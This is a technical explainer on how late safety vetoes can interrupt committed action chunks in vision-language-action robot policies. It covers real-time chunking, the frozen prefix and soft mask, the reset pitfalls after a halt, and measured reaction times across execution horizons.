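# Interrupting committed action chunks from vision-language-action robot policies

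## Action chunks and the problem of a late veto

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a large neural network that maps camera images, a language instruction and a robot's joint readings to motor commands. In many current VLA policies, each pass through the network produces an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that often covers about a second. The robot carries out much of that chunk before a newer camera image can influence its motion.

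For example, an arm is clearing a kitchen table under such a policy. The network has turned camera images into one second of motion, and the arm is half a second into it, swinging a plate towards a dish rack, when a person reaches across for a cup. The images used to plan the motion show no hand. A monitor, perhaps a depth camera or a second model running alongside the policy, detects the hand and returns a veto, a judgment from outside the policy's normal output that the current motion must not continue. This is a late veto because the chunk has already started to run. The veto's effect on the remaining half second of planned motion depends on how the robot's software stores and releases those actions.

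### Why the policy outputs chunks

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the field's reference designs, a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The policy joins a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to a network of 300 million parameters that generates motion. For each chunk, it encodes two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles, then turns random noise into 50 actions over ten refinement steps. With three images, this takes 73 ms on a consumer graphics card. Most of the robots in the paper expect a command every 20 ms, so 50 actions cover a full second, whereas a single action per pass would leave the motors without a fresh command for about three periods out of every four.

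Slow inference is only part of the reason robot policies use action chunks, and historically it was not the main one. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) brought chunking into robot imitation learning with a method called Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). The term comes from psychology, where it describes actions that people group together and carry out as one unit. The ACT network needed about 10 ms per pass on a robot that ran at 50 Hz, so it was fast enough to predict one action at a time. Chunking was meant to reduce compounding error, in which a policy trained to copy human demonstrations makes a small mistake, lands in a slightly unfamiliar position, makes a larger mistake there, and drifts. An 8-to-14-second task at 50 Hz contains 400 to 700 decisions, and chunks of k actions divide that number by k. Zhao and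 colleagues trained a separate policy for each chunk length on two simulated tasks. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly for longer ones.

In the same year, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Diffusion Policy* that predicting sequences also makes actions more consistent. Their test robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on the left or the right. A policy that samples each action separately may keep switching sides and jitter in place, while one that samples a sequence keeps to one side for the length of that sequence. Their robot commits to the predicted sequence for a fixed time before replanning. They found that executing eight actions worked best on most of their tasks, and that longer runs lowered success because the robot reacted too slowly.

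So a faster computer would shorten the delay in the kitchen scene but would not eliminate chunks. Recent measurements on larger policies point in the same direction, though less clearly. In *PACE*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5, the successor to π0, on 50 simulated two-armed tasks and changed only how many actions of each 50-action chunk the robot executed. Success was 48.8% with five actions, 57.8% with 25 and 53.4% with all 50. Results on single tasks varied erratically. On one that involves pressing a bell, success peaked near six actions, dropped by almost 40 points around 25 and recovered near 35. On a real Franka arm placing objects on a plate, five actions did slightly better than 25 (87% against 82%). Because replanning more often sometimes improves performance and sometimes makes it much worse, engineers cannot simply shorten the executed part until late vetoes stop mattering.

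### Four quantities that set the timing

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) defines notation that later work has largely kept. The prediction horizon H is the number of actions in a chunk, and the execution horizon s is the number the robot executes before switching to a newer chunk. The control period Δt is how long each action lasts. The inference delay d is the number of control periods between an observation and the chunk computed from it.

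For π0.5 they used H = 50 and Δt = 20 ms, so a chunk covers 1 second of motion. The robot usually executes s = 25 actions, or half a second of motion, and discards the other 25. With their own execution method, the model took 97 ms and the local network added 10 to 20 ms, so the delay d was about 6 control periods. That is a favourable case. They also cite a measurement of 321 ms, or 16 control periods at this rate, for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy that researchers had optimised for speed.

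Training fixes H, but the operator can change s at deployment. In the kitchen, the operator set s = 50, so the arm runs the whole chunk and 25 actions remain when the hand appears. With s = 25, the cameras would have taken new images just as the hand appeared, but only by luck. If the hand had appeared a moment later, the cameras would not have captured it until most of another cycle had passed. Between images the arm runs open-loop, meaning that it carries out planned actions without newer camera data. The arm still uses its joint sensors to correct its position, but they cannot detect a hand that it has not touched.

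### Pausing for the next chunk, or computing it on the move

Under synchronous execution, the robot finishes the actions it was going to execute, stands still while the network computes the next chunk, and starts again. According to Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), the company ran π0, π0.5 and the related π0-FAST this way for all their published measurements. Starting each chunk from rest avoids mismatches between chunks, but with 25 actions per cycle and roughly 90 ms of inference and network delay, the arm stands still for about 15% of the task. The human demonstrations contain no such pauses, so the policy also encounters dynamics that were absent from training.

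During the pause, the arm is at rest and has not started the next chunk, so a safety monitor can reject the whole chunk without having to brake the arm. This depends on position control, in which each action is a target position and an arm with no new target stays where it is.

Asynchronous execution removes the pause by starting the next inference while the current chunk is still running. By the time the new chunk is ready, the images it is based on are d periods old, and it may follow a different route. If the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, switching directly causes a violent jump. Real-time chunking, proposed by Black, Galliker and Levine, addresses this by setting the first d actions of the new chunk to the old chunk's values, which will have run by then anyway, and generating the rest to fit. These fixed actions are called the frozen prefix.

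Other systems manage the handover with a queue. In *SmolVLA* (2025), the robot's computer requests a new chunk once the queue falls below a set fraction of a full chunk. At a threshold of 0.7, it sends the request after about 30% of the actions have run. A long queue keeps the robot supplied with actions when the network is slow, but it can also prolong outdated behaviour, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. According to *React When You Need To* (2026), existing asynchronous methods typically call the policy continuously or at a preset rate, whether or not the scene has changed. The person's hand therefore has no effect on when the next chunk arrives. Because some chunk is always running under asynchronous execution, practically every veto comes late.

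### Where a veto can enter

The remaining 25 actions pass through several layers of software and hardware between the network and the motors, and a veto has a different effect at each layer.

The policy server, the computer that runs the network, is at the top. *FASTER* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a server with a powerful graphics processor answers requests from a client, the program that drives the robot. A veto that reaches only the server can withhold or alter the next chunk, but it can't change what happens to the plate because the server has already sent the 25 actions that matter.

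The client's action queue holds pending actions and releases one per control period. Most software vetoes act here, and they can take effect at the next action, within 20 ms. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for actions whose danger depends on what the objects in the scene are, places a wrapper around the policy that replaces the intended action with a command to hold still and optionally opens the gripper. *ActFovea* (2026), a runtime monitor that checks whether images and actions remain consistent, can scale the motion down, reduce the number of actions the robot will execute, or replace them with holds.

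The arm can restart after the monitor empties the queue. *Physical AI* lists cancellation and the handling of expired results among the things a runtime needs. In the kitchen example, suppose the monitor clears the queue while the server is halfway through computing the next chunk from images that predate the hand. About 50 ms later that chunk arrives, the queue fills, and the arm starts moving towards the rack again. In *SmolVLA*'s design, an empty queue also makes the server process the newest observation, even one that it would otherwise skip as a near-duplicate. A client that treats an empty queue as a need for more actions will restart the arm unless the veto also blocks the refill.

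Below the queue, many systems interpolate between commands. Chi and colleagues' policy sent a UR5 arm 10 commands a second, and their software interpolated linearly between them to give the arm 125 set-points a second. A veto at this layer can act without waiting for the next command. It can also slow the arm without changing its path, with finer control than a veto on whole actions allows.

The set-points go to the joint servos. In Zhao and colleagues' robot, these are controllers inside each motor that drive the joint towards its target position, with a force that grows with the gap between the target and the actual position. If the arm is already pressing on something when the software freezes the last target, the gap remains and so does the pressure. The arm may therefore keep pushing against the person's wrist if the veto's hold command comes after contact.

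The robot's own safety controller comes last, and it can trigger a protective stop without consulting the policy or the queue. Black, Galliker and Levine triggered one unintentionally while testing a comparison method that averages overlapping chunks. With 100 or 200 ms of added delay, the method made the arms oscillate so strongly that the protective stop activated. The stop responded to the robot's motion, so such a controller may not react to an arm swinging smoothly towards a person's hand before contact, unless a separate sensor alerts it to people.

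### Two meanings of "committed"

Papers on chunked policies often call some actions "committed", and the word covers two situations. In *X-World* (2026), a robot-control model that runs asynchronously, the committed prefix is the set of queued actions that the policy reuses unchanged when it computes the next chunk. Chi and colleagues use the verb in much the same way. An action is committed in software when no later inference call will replace it, though any other program with access to the queue can still delete it.

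Physical commitment depends on momentum and contact. Suppose the gripper is moving at 0.5 m/s, with 25 actions left that would carry it another 25 cm. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it stops in 0.1 seconds, after 2.5 cm. All 25 cm are committed in software, since the arm was going to run the chunk to its end, but only the first 2.5 cm are unavoidable, plus whatever distance the arm covers before the monitor triggers a stop. At twice the speed, the braking distance quadruples to 10 cm, out of a remaining path of 50 cm. Most of a chunk is therefore committed only in software, and a veto that reaches the right layer can still cancel it.

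Physical changes, as well as distance, can commit a robot. Black, Galliker and Levine tested π0.5 on tasks that included lighting a candle with a match, and once the match has caught, stopping the robot will not put it out. A plate halfway out of the gripper poses a similar problem. *HazardArena* uses "commit" in something close to this physical sense. Its wrapper applies the veto mainly before the commit point, partly because a later intervention can be physically unstable and partly because it reveals less about the policy under test. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, where the danger is built into the task from the start, but it offers little help in the kitchen, where the hand appeared after the motion had begun.

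### What a late veto can do

The crudest response is to halt. Either the software replaces the remaining actions with holds or the safety controller stops the joints, and the arm comes to rest as quickly as it can. Where it stops doesn't depend on the planned path or the task. In high-risk cases, *ActFovea* can add one reverse movement of limited size before the holds, which at least moves the arm back from whatever it was approaching.

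The arm can also brake along the path, following the chunk's route more and more slowly until it stops somewhere on it. If the policy had curved the motion to avoid a glass, the plate still avoids the glass. Scaling the actions down can take the arm off the route. When actions are increments of movement, as they appear to be in *ActFovea*, where zero means no motion, multiplying each by 0.5 produces a half-size copy of the route. The copy lies on the original along a straight stretch but cuts the corner on a bend.

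The client can also delete the remaining queued actions, take new images and ask the policy for a new chunk. This requires few changes to the system, since clients already discard the end of a chunk whenever s is smaller than H. The robot has nothing to execute until the new chunk arrives, so in the kitchen example the arm would wait for about d periods, roughly 120 ms, and then follow a plan based on images that include the hand. That plan may still fail to avoid the hand, depending on what the policy outputs.

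Finally, the software can rewrite the remaining actions while the arm keeps moving, bending the last 25 cm of the path around the hand and on to the rack. Of the four responses, this is the only one that may finish the task without a stop, but it is also the most demanding. The new actions must be ready before the arm reaches the first of them and must match its speed at that point, or the servos receive the same sort of jump that a careless switch between chunks produces.

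## Real-time chunking and which actions can still change

Many robots that run VLA policies already use real-time chunking (RTC) to rewrite the rest of a chunk about twice a second while the arm is moving, with no veto involved. Black, Galliker and Levine designed RTC to keep consecutive chunks consistent. It has no input for a safety judgment, but its rules determine how soon a new camera image can change the motion and how much influence the old motion keeps after that.

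### One cycle

RTC runs two threads that share a stored chunk. Every 20 ms, the control thread fetches the next stored action and saves the newest camera images and joint readings. Once the robot is 25 actions into the chunk, the inference thread copies the remaining 25 and starts computing a new chunk from the newest images.

The computation time isn't known at that moment, so the thread estimates how many old actions will run in the meantime, using the longest of the last ten recorded delays. Overestimating does little harm to smoothness, since the new chunk merely agrees with the old one for longer than necessary, but it matters more for a veto. Suppose one call takes 16 control periods because the network stalls, and later calls go back to taking 6. The thread still sets the delay d to 16 for the next ten calls, or about five seconds. New chunks arrive after 120 ms, but each one follows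 the old motion for its first 320 ms.

When the new chunk is ready, the thread swaps it in immediately, shifts the index so that the robot continues from the right action, and records the actual delay. With actions numbered from 0 and d = 6, actions 0 to 5 are the frozen prefix, and the robot starts the new chunk at action 6. It runs through action 30, because it executes actions 25 to 30 while the network computes the next chunk. The last 19 actions never run. The old chunk has to last until the next one arrives, so d can be at most H − s, which is 25 periods or half a second here.

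### How the old chunk shapes the new one

Like π0, π0.5 refines random noise into a chunk by a method called flow matching, here in five steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which is the amount by which to change every action in the chunk. RTC adds a correction to that velocity. It estimates what the finished chunk would look like, subtracts the estimate from the old chunk's remaining actions, and multiplies the difference for each action by a weight. It then sends the result backwards through the network to find the change that would shrink the difference. The corrected velocity is

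v + min(β, (1 − τ) / (τ r²)) · (Y − Â)ᵀ diag(W) ∂Â/∂A

τ runs from 0 to 1 over the steps, A is the unfinished chunk, Â is the estimate of the finished one, Y contains the old chunk's remaining actions, W contains the weights, and r² = (1 − τ)² / (τ² + (1 − τ)²). The cap β is 5. Without it, the factor in front would be infinite at the first step, and Black, Galliker and Levine found that large factors made the chunks diverge with only five steps. With the cap, the factor is 5, 4.25, 2.17, 2.17 and 4.25 over the five steps.

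The backward passes raise the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms, so RTC adds about one control period to the delay it is meant to hide. A scheme that needs less computation would put the old actions into the random starting chunk and leave the remaining steps unchanged. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that way in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, but the overlapping actions drifted away from the old chunk as the steps went on, so the pull towards the old motion has to act at every step.

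The weights form what Black, Galliker and Levine call a soft mask:

- Wᵢ = 1 for i < d
- Wᵢ = cᵢ · (e^cᵢ − 1) / (e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where cᵢ = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)
- Wᵢ = 0 for i ≥ H − s

For H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the denominator of cᵢ is 20. Action 15 has c = 10/20 = 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.5 × 0.649 / 1.718, or 0.19. The table also has a column for s = 6, the shortest execution horizon possible with this delay. At s = 6, the network starts a new chunk as soon as it finishes the last one.

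| Action | Time after the image | Weight, s = 25 | Weight, s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 100 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 120 ms | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 200 ms | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 300 ms | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 400 ms | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 480 ms | 0.001 | 0.20 |

In simulation, RTC did better the more often it replanned, which suggests shortening s to make the robot more reactive. The right-hand column shows a drawback. The robot takes new images four times as often, but the two chunks overlap for longer and the formula spreads the pull over the whole overlap, so the weight 300 milliseconds after the image is 0.48 instead of 0.19.

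A weight of 0.88 scales an error term. It does not mean that action 6 will be 88% old motion and 12% new, because every step also includes the network's own velocity, computed from the new image. Action 6 can still move far from its old value if the new image changes that velocity a lot, but will stay close to it if the change is slight.

The correction also reaches actions whose weight is zero, because the backward pass runs through a network that relates all the actions in a chunk to one another. An error at action 8 can therefore change action 40, which is how the end of the chunk comes to fit the beginning.

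### What this means for a veto

In the kitchen scene, suppose the inference thread takes its images just after the hand appears. The motion does not change for about 120 ms, during which a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 6 cm. The new chunk takes over from action 6, but the guidance pulls it towards the planned swing to the dish rack. This pull is strongest over the first few actions, which are the ones that would have to turn the gripper away from the hand.

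The soft mask is meant to keep the new chunk from changing strategy. Freezing only the first d actions often let the policy jump from one valid route to another, especially when d was small, and the weights beyond the prefix reduced those jumps. According to Physical Intelligence, a new chunk may differ because the model is reacting to new information or because it happened to sample another strategy. The guidance reduces both kinds of difference, including a swerve away from a hand.

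So far this assumes that the policy would change course to avoid the hazard. RTC adds the old chunk's remaining actions to the policy's usual inputs, but it doesn't add the veto. The hand appears in the new images, but the policy will avoid it only if training taught it something about hands. The problem is harder when the veto comes from a semantic judge, a vision-language model that decides from the meaning of the scene whether an action is dangerous. Suppose the arm is tipping a bottle over a mug, and the judge recognises that the bottle contains bleach. The picture and the instruction haven't changed since the policy planned the pour. Given the same inputs, plus a pull towards the pour already in progress, the next chunk will very probably continue it.

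A program could pass on the veto by changing the instruction, for example to "put the bottle down". If the training data included similar instructions, the new chunk would depend on the new words. However, its first actions would still be frozen, and the next ones would still be guided towards the pour.

*VLA-Corrector* (2026) makes a related criticism of RTC. RTC replans at regular intervals and delivers "a newer ordinary chunk", but it produces no signal that something has gone wrong and has no target that leads away from the failure. A veto supplies the signal but not the target. *VLA-Corrector* compares what the cameras show with a prediction of how the scene should change, cancels the outdated actions when the mismatch persists, and steers the next chunk towards a recovery.

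*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that adjusts the next action at every control step, using the latest observation. It works with an existing policy without retraining it and can run alongside RTC, so it can change actions in the frozen prefix that the large policy cannot. However, the small network learns corrections that help the task succeed, so it would respond to a hand only if doing so helped during training. It also has no input for a veto.

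### What the robot tests measured

Black, Galliker and Levine tested RTC on a two-armed robot in six tasks: lighting a candle, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of laundry and moving dishes into a sink. They ran 480 episodes, or 28 hours of robot time. To imitate larger models or distant servers, they repeated the tests with 100 and 200 ms of added delay, which raised d from about 6 to 11 and 16. They compared RTC with synchronous execution and with two versions of temporal ensembling, the averaging method that tripped the protective stop once they added delay.

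Each episode's score was its throughput, the share of the task's steps completed divided by the time taken. RTC had the highest throughput at all three delays, significantly so at the two longer ones. Its throughput did not fall as the delay grew, while synchronous execution's fell steadily. RTC also took less time than synchronous execution even with the pauses between chunks excluded, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes and retried less often.

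That is good evidence that RTC keeps a robot working through slow inference, but much weaker evidence about hazards. Matches, pillows and dishes stay where they are until the robot moves them, so an image that is 320 ms old is nearly as useful as a fresh one. A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s covers 16 cm before a new image can affect it with d = 16, compared with 6 cm with d = 6, but this difference would barely affect throughput on these tasks. The accompanying simulations involved fast motion, such as throwing, catching and balancing, and RTC again tolerated delay better than the alternatives. However, they scored task success and included no outside intervention.

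The delay also depends on the network and the robot's onboard computer, and every part of it lengthens the frozen prefix. A full round trip took 109 ms on the stationary robot and 139 ms on the mobile one. The mobile robot took longer because its network was slower and a weaker onboard computer had to resize the images.

### Moving the prefix into training

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, December 2025) removes the backward passes by training the policy to continue a given prefix of actions. For each training example, a delay d is picked at random, and the network receives the first d actions of a human demonstration unaltered. It learns to generate only the rest, and the training loss ignores the prefix. On the robot, the software supplies the d old actions that will run during inference, and the network continues from there.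 The change takes a few lines of code and doesn't alter the robot's own software.

The real-robot tests used π0.6, a later policy from Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned to build cardboard boxes and make espresso. The full round trip averaged 108 ms with the trained version of RTC and 135 ms with the original, so the delay d fell from about 7 steps to 5. Success rates and task times were similar, and both methods were faster than synchronous execution. In simulation, the trained version solved more tasks once the delay reached two steps, and its lead grew with the delay. At delays of zero and one, it was slightly worse.

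A new image can therefore affect the motion about two control periods, or 40 ms, earlier. For a veto, the larger change is in the actions after the prefix. The trained version uses only the first d old actions and has no soft mask, so nothing explicitly pulls action d and later actions towards the old plan. In the kitchen, the network receives the position the arm will be in when the new chunk takes over, and from there it can plan a route away from the hand.

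The policy still tends to continue the old motion, because the prefix and its continuation always come from the same demonstration during training. The network learns that an arm swinging towards a rack usually keeps swinging towards it. Reversals halfway through a motion are presumably rare in demonstrations of box building, so the policy has had little practice at them. Throughput scores do not show how far it would depart from the old motion when the image calls for it.

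Black, Ren and colleagues list the missing soft mask as a limitation and hope that later work will combine the two methods. Researchers have since tried to do this. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) divides the chunk into a committed prefix, a window with soft conditioning, and a free tail. The designer chooses where the window ends, and a zero-length window leaves only the prefix constrained. Liu and colleagues train their policy, Legato, on a schedule that holds the first actions to the old chunk and then relaxes gradually. Across five real tasks, Legato improved smoothness and completion time by about 10% compared with RTC. They consider it an advantage that the overlap becomes "intrinsically less mutable", because this discourages the policy from switching between competing ways of doing the task.

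The same property is a drawback for a veto, but Legato offers one way round it. Legato randomises the schedule during training and gives it to the network as an input, so an operator can change the length of the gradual part without retraining. A monitor could in principle shorten that part when a veto arrives, which would give the policy more freedom just after the frozen prefix. The researchers designed this control for smoothness and varying delays, and did not test it for vetoes.

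Training also limits the delay a policy can handle. Black, Ren and colleagues sampled delays of up to 10 steps for their real robot, which covers 200 ms at 50 Hz. The developer nepyope describes what happens beyond such a limit in the notes to a shirt-folding policy, also trained for delays of up to 10 steps. The usual delay on the reference hardware is about 7 frames, or 230 ms at 30 frames a second. If a call exceeds 10 frames, the software discards the chunk and tries again, and only a sustained overrun is fatal. This is a reasonable way to protect the policy from inputs that were absent from its training. But the discarded chunk may be the first one computed from an image of the hand, and the arm then follows the old chunk for at least the length of another call.

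### Resetting after a halt

RTC works only if the robot executes the frozen actions, and a halt prevents that. Suppose the arm moves 1 cm per action, which is 0.5 m/s at 50 Hz. A veto arrives after two of the six frozen actions, and a wrapper replaces the other four with commands to hold still. The network gets no input about the replacement, so it finishes a chunk that continues from action 5. If the wrapper then lets the motion through, action 6 requires the arm to move 5 cm in 20 ms. RTC was designed to prevent this kind of jump, and the servos receive the command while the arm is next to the hand that caused the veto.

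The problem is different if the halt works by no longer requesting actions. In the published algorithm, each request advances the chunk's index and saves the newest images, so without requests the index stops, no new inference starts, and the stored images date from before the halt. If the veto came at action 10 and the operator resumes ten seconds later, the arm continues with action 10 of the vetoed chunk. It runs 15 more actions before the next inference begins and another 6 while the network computes, so the vetoed motion lasts for 420 ms after the operator resumes.

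A wrapper that keeps requesting actions and discarding them avoids that replay, but the index keeps advancing while the arm stands still. After half a second, the plan is 25 cm ahead of the gripper, and the next inference receives images of a stationary arm with an action prefix for a moving one.

The delay buffer can also record wrong values. RTC measures delay by counting the actions requested during an inference call. If the requests stop two actions into a call, RTC records a delay of 2 even though the call took its usual six periods. Taking the maximum of ten entries hides one low value unless the software has just emptied the buffer. The recorded delay can also be too high, up to 25, if a halt stalls the inference thread while the actions keep running. After a recorded delay of 25, the next ten calls treat the entire overlap as frozen, and the policy cannot change the motion for half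 a second at a time.

To restart safely, the software must therefore clear the queue, discard any chunk still being computed, delete the remainder of the old chunk, and reset the delay buffer to its initial estimate. It then takes new images and computes a chunk with no old actions to match. Execution starts at action 0 because the arm waited and none of the new chunk's time has passed. The restart is therefore equivalent to one step of synchronous execution.

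If the arm is still braking when inference starts, an empty prefix would also be wrong, because the arm will keep moving for several more periods. The prefix should instead contain the braking motion, which is about five slowing actions followed by one at rest for an arm that needs 0.1 seconds to stop. These rules follow from the algorithm, but Black, Galliker and Levine did not test a halt. A policy trained with prefixes may handle a hard-braking prefix badly if its demonstrations contained nothing similar.

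LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot-learning library, keeps pending actions in a queue object. In the example code of Hugging Face's *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)*, a background thread reads the remaining actions from the queue, passes them to the policy as the old chunk, and merges the result into the queue. The caller supplies the delay as a number. The example has no code for handling a halt, so anyone who adds a veto must also write the reset.

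The guide uses "execution horizon" differently, to mean the number of steps over which the new chunk should agree with the old one, and suggests 8 to 12. At LeRobot's default rate of 30 actions a second, a value of 10 ends the pull toward the old chunk about 330 ms after the image, compared with 500 ms in the settings used by Black, Galliker and Levine. Another option gives full weight to the frozen actions and none to later ones, which removes the soft part of the mask. This may be better for a robot that has to respond to vetoes, though its motion would be less smooth.

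Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* states that the RTC queue persists between recorded episodes in the continuous recording mode of LeRobot's deployment tool, because the robot does not reset between them. In another mode, a person can pause the policy with the space bar, correct the robot by hand, and resume. The guide does not specify whether the queue is emptied before the policy resumes. The arm could be anywhere after a manual correction, so actions queued before the pause would probably be wrong for its new position.

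Skipping actions to compensate for inference delay can cause a jerk when a robot starts from rest. When a new chunk arrives, LeRobot's queue estimates the delay and skips the actions whose time has passed. *Remote rtc* (grach0v, 2026), a code contribution submitted in March, describes a run that began with the robot standing still during inference. The queue still skipped 210 of 300 actions, and the first movement was a jerk. The proposed fix sets the delay to zero if the robot consumed no actions during inference. A robot that has just halted and cleared its queue is in the same position, so it needs the same rule. The contribution also adds a function for clearing the queue.

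Its test run gives an idea of the delays outside a well-equipped laboratory. With π0.5 on a remote server, the median round trip was 322 ms, and the queue usually held 35 actions, or about 1.2 seconds of motion at 30 actions per second. An automated code review also found that the exit command in the robot program stops only the thread that calls it. If the thread that fetches new chunks fails and exits, the thread that drives the arm may keep sending queued actions until none are left.

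Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *FluxVLA Engine*, describe a platform that matches chunks by clock time. It divides the time since the old chunk began by the control period to find the current position in that chunk, then takes the old actions from there on. They warn that a prefix without this alignment may be stale. The method corrects for irregular delays but not for a halt, because the clock keeps running while the arm is stopped. After a 0.4-second halt at 50 Hz, it would select actions 20 steps ahead of where the arm stopped, unless the halt also resets the chunk's starting time.

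The platform keeps a second record of the old motion in an optional smoothing stage, which copies the start of each new trajectory from the previously scheduled one and continues from its scheduled position, velocity and acceleration. After a halt, the scheduled values are still those of a moving arm, so a reset has to clear this record too. The platform supports cancelling a trajectory, but it leaves collision avoidance, torque limits and certified emergency stopping to the robot's own controller.

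## Measured reaction times at different execution horizons

If a robot has no monitor and cannot change a chunk once it has started, it can respond to a hazard only after its cameras take new images, the network computes a chunk from them, and an action from that chunk reaches the motors. The response time depends on the execution horizon s and the inference delay d.

### Worst case and average

The worst moment for a hand to appear is just after the cameras have taken their images. The arm carries on until the next images, and then for as long as the network needs to turn them into actions:

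worst-case delay = time between observations + inference delay

Under synchronous execution, the time between images includes the pause for inference, so the worst-case reaction time includes inference twice. With s = 25, π0.5 moves for 500 ms and then stands still for about 90 ms, so images are 590 ms apart and the worst case is 590 + 90 = 680 ms. Under RTC, the network computes while the arm moves, so images are only 500 ms apart. The frozen prefix adds six control periods, or 120 ms, for a worst case of 620 ms. With s = 6, the shortest horizon possible at this delay, the worst case is 120 + 120 = 240 ms.

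The 60 ms difference overstates RTC's advantage at s = 25, and RTC may be less safe. The synchronous arm is at rest for 180 ms of its 680 ms reaction time, so it spends 500 ms carrying out motion that the network planned from observations that did not include the hand. The RTC arm never stops, so it carries out such motion for all 620 ms.

The prediction horizon H does not appear in the formula, so a policy that predicts 50 actions and runs 10 responds as quickly as one that predicts 10 and runs them all, provided inference takes equally long. The kitchen arm responds slowly because its operator set the execution horizon s to 50. If it runs synchronously, its worst-case reaction time is 1,180 ms.

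Under RTC, the execution horizon s cannot be smaller than the inference delay d, so the worst-case reaction time cannot fall below 2d control periods. At d = 16, this minimum is 640 ms, which is longer than the worst case with d = 6 and s = 25.

Most hazards will not appear at the worst moment. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Catch Me If You Can*, give a formula for the average case. If a change is equally likely at any point between two updates, the robot waits for half the interval on average:

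average delay = T_update + (R / 2) · Δt

T_update is the running time of whichever module takes in the new image, and R is the number of actions the robot executes between updates. Ji and colleagues used the formula to compare four policies. GR00T is Nvidia's VLA policy, FiS-VLA pairs a slow module with a faster one, and VLA-Feedback is their own system. The last column of the table uses their formula with a control period of 20 ms.

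| Policy | R | T_update | Average delay | With Δt = 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 160 ms | 160 ms + ½Δt | 170 ms |
| GR00T | 16 | 80 ms | 80 ms + 8Δt | 240 ms |
| FiS-VLA | 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms + ½Δt | 50 ms |
| VLA-Feedback | 1 | 2 ms | 2 ms + ½Δt | 12 ms |

These are estimates calculated from running times, not measurements of a robot's response. The formula counts only the time spent executing actions, which suits asynchronous execution. If the robot pauses for inference, a hazard can also appear during the pause. A synchronous OpenVLA robot would take images every 180 ms at this control period, so its average delay would be 90 + 160 = 250 ms instead of 170 ms. With the pauses included, π0.5 at s = 25 averages about 385 ms under synchronous execution. Under RTC, it averages 370 ms at s = 25 and 180 ms at s = 6.

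### Timing a key press

*REACT* (2026), a paper on running π0.5 with fresher images, measures reaction time directly in a test called the Reaction Game. A Franka arm had to press a key when an indicator on a monitor turned green at a random moment, and a script timed the interval from the colour change to the key press. Human operators also did the task by remote control, with the same arm, monitor and keyboard.

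The table lists the schedules the researchers tried, at 30 actions per second. The time between images comes from the paper's figures for inference and execution. The last column is the calculated standard deviation of the waiting time alone, which is T/√12 if the light is equally likely to change at any point in a cycle of length T.

| Schedule | Time between images | Time to key press (mean ± SD) | SD from waiting alone |
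|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 50 actions, run 50 | 1,734 ms | 1,505 ± 502 ms | 501 ms |
| Predict 50, run 10 | 400 ms | 768 ± 113 ms | 115 ms |
| Predict 10, run 10 | 400 ms | 772 ± 119 ms | 115 ms |
| Trained RTC, run 10 | 333 ms | 747 ± 123 ms | 96 ms |
| The paper's own method, run 10 | 333 ms | 734 ± 94 ms | 96 ms |
| Human operators | – | 705 ± 73 ms | – |

When the robot ran all 50 actions, it took 800 ms longer than the human operators. The spread of its times is almost exactly what the random wait would produce, so the variation probably came from the point in the chunk at which the light changed. The close match for the 10-action schedules is weaker evidence, because the human operators' times varied by 73 ms without any chunks. The formula also roughly predicts the gap between running 50 actions and running 10. It gives average delays of 934 ms and 267 ms, a difference of 667 ms,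 compared with a measured difference of 737 ms.

Cutting the executed part from 50 actions to 10 gave nearly all the available reduction in reaction time. The four schedules that run 10 actions differ by at most 38 ms, which is small compared with the spread of about 100 ms within each. The paper's own method came within 29 ms of the human operators, but the human figure includes the operators' own reaction time and the arm's travel to the key, so 29 ms is not the policy's response time.

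That method keeps a buffer of 50 actions in five blocks of 10, each at a different stage of refinement. At every update, the network refines all five blocks by one step using the newest available images. The robot then executes the first block, and the method adds a block of random noise to the end of the buffer. By the time a block runs, the network has refined it using five successive sets of images. The network never starts a chunk from scratch, so the plan is less likely to jump to a different strategy between updates.

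In a second test, which is closer to a safety problem, the robot had to pour rice up to a mark and stop. When π0.5 ran all 50 actions, it succeeded in 3% of trials because it kept pouring past the mark. Running 10 of the 50 actions raised success to 33%, and the paper's own method reached 63%. Neither the policy trained on 10-action chunks nor trained RTC ever succeeded, although both reacted about as quickly as the others in the Reaction Game. RTC's jerky tilting often spilled the rice. The other short-horizon policies paused for no reason or went back to grasp the container again.

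### Why replanning more often can fail

The same researchers ran six everyday tasks on two real two-armed robots, with 30 trials of each. Average success was 58.7% when π0.5 ran all 50 actions and 35.9% when it ran 10 of them. The policy trained on 10-action chunks averaged 21.0%. Success fell most on unscrewing a bottle cap, where running 50 actions succeeded in 36% of trials on one robot and 57% on the other, and running 10 never succeeded on either.

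*REACT* explains how a policy can get stuck when it replans every ten actions, or every third of a second of motion. Unscrewing a cap requires the gripper to close, twist and release. Ten actions bring the gripper to the cap but do not complete the grasp, so the next images look almost the same as the last ones and the policy begins the approach again. Frequent replanning also gives the policy more chances to switch between equally sensible strategies.

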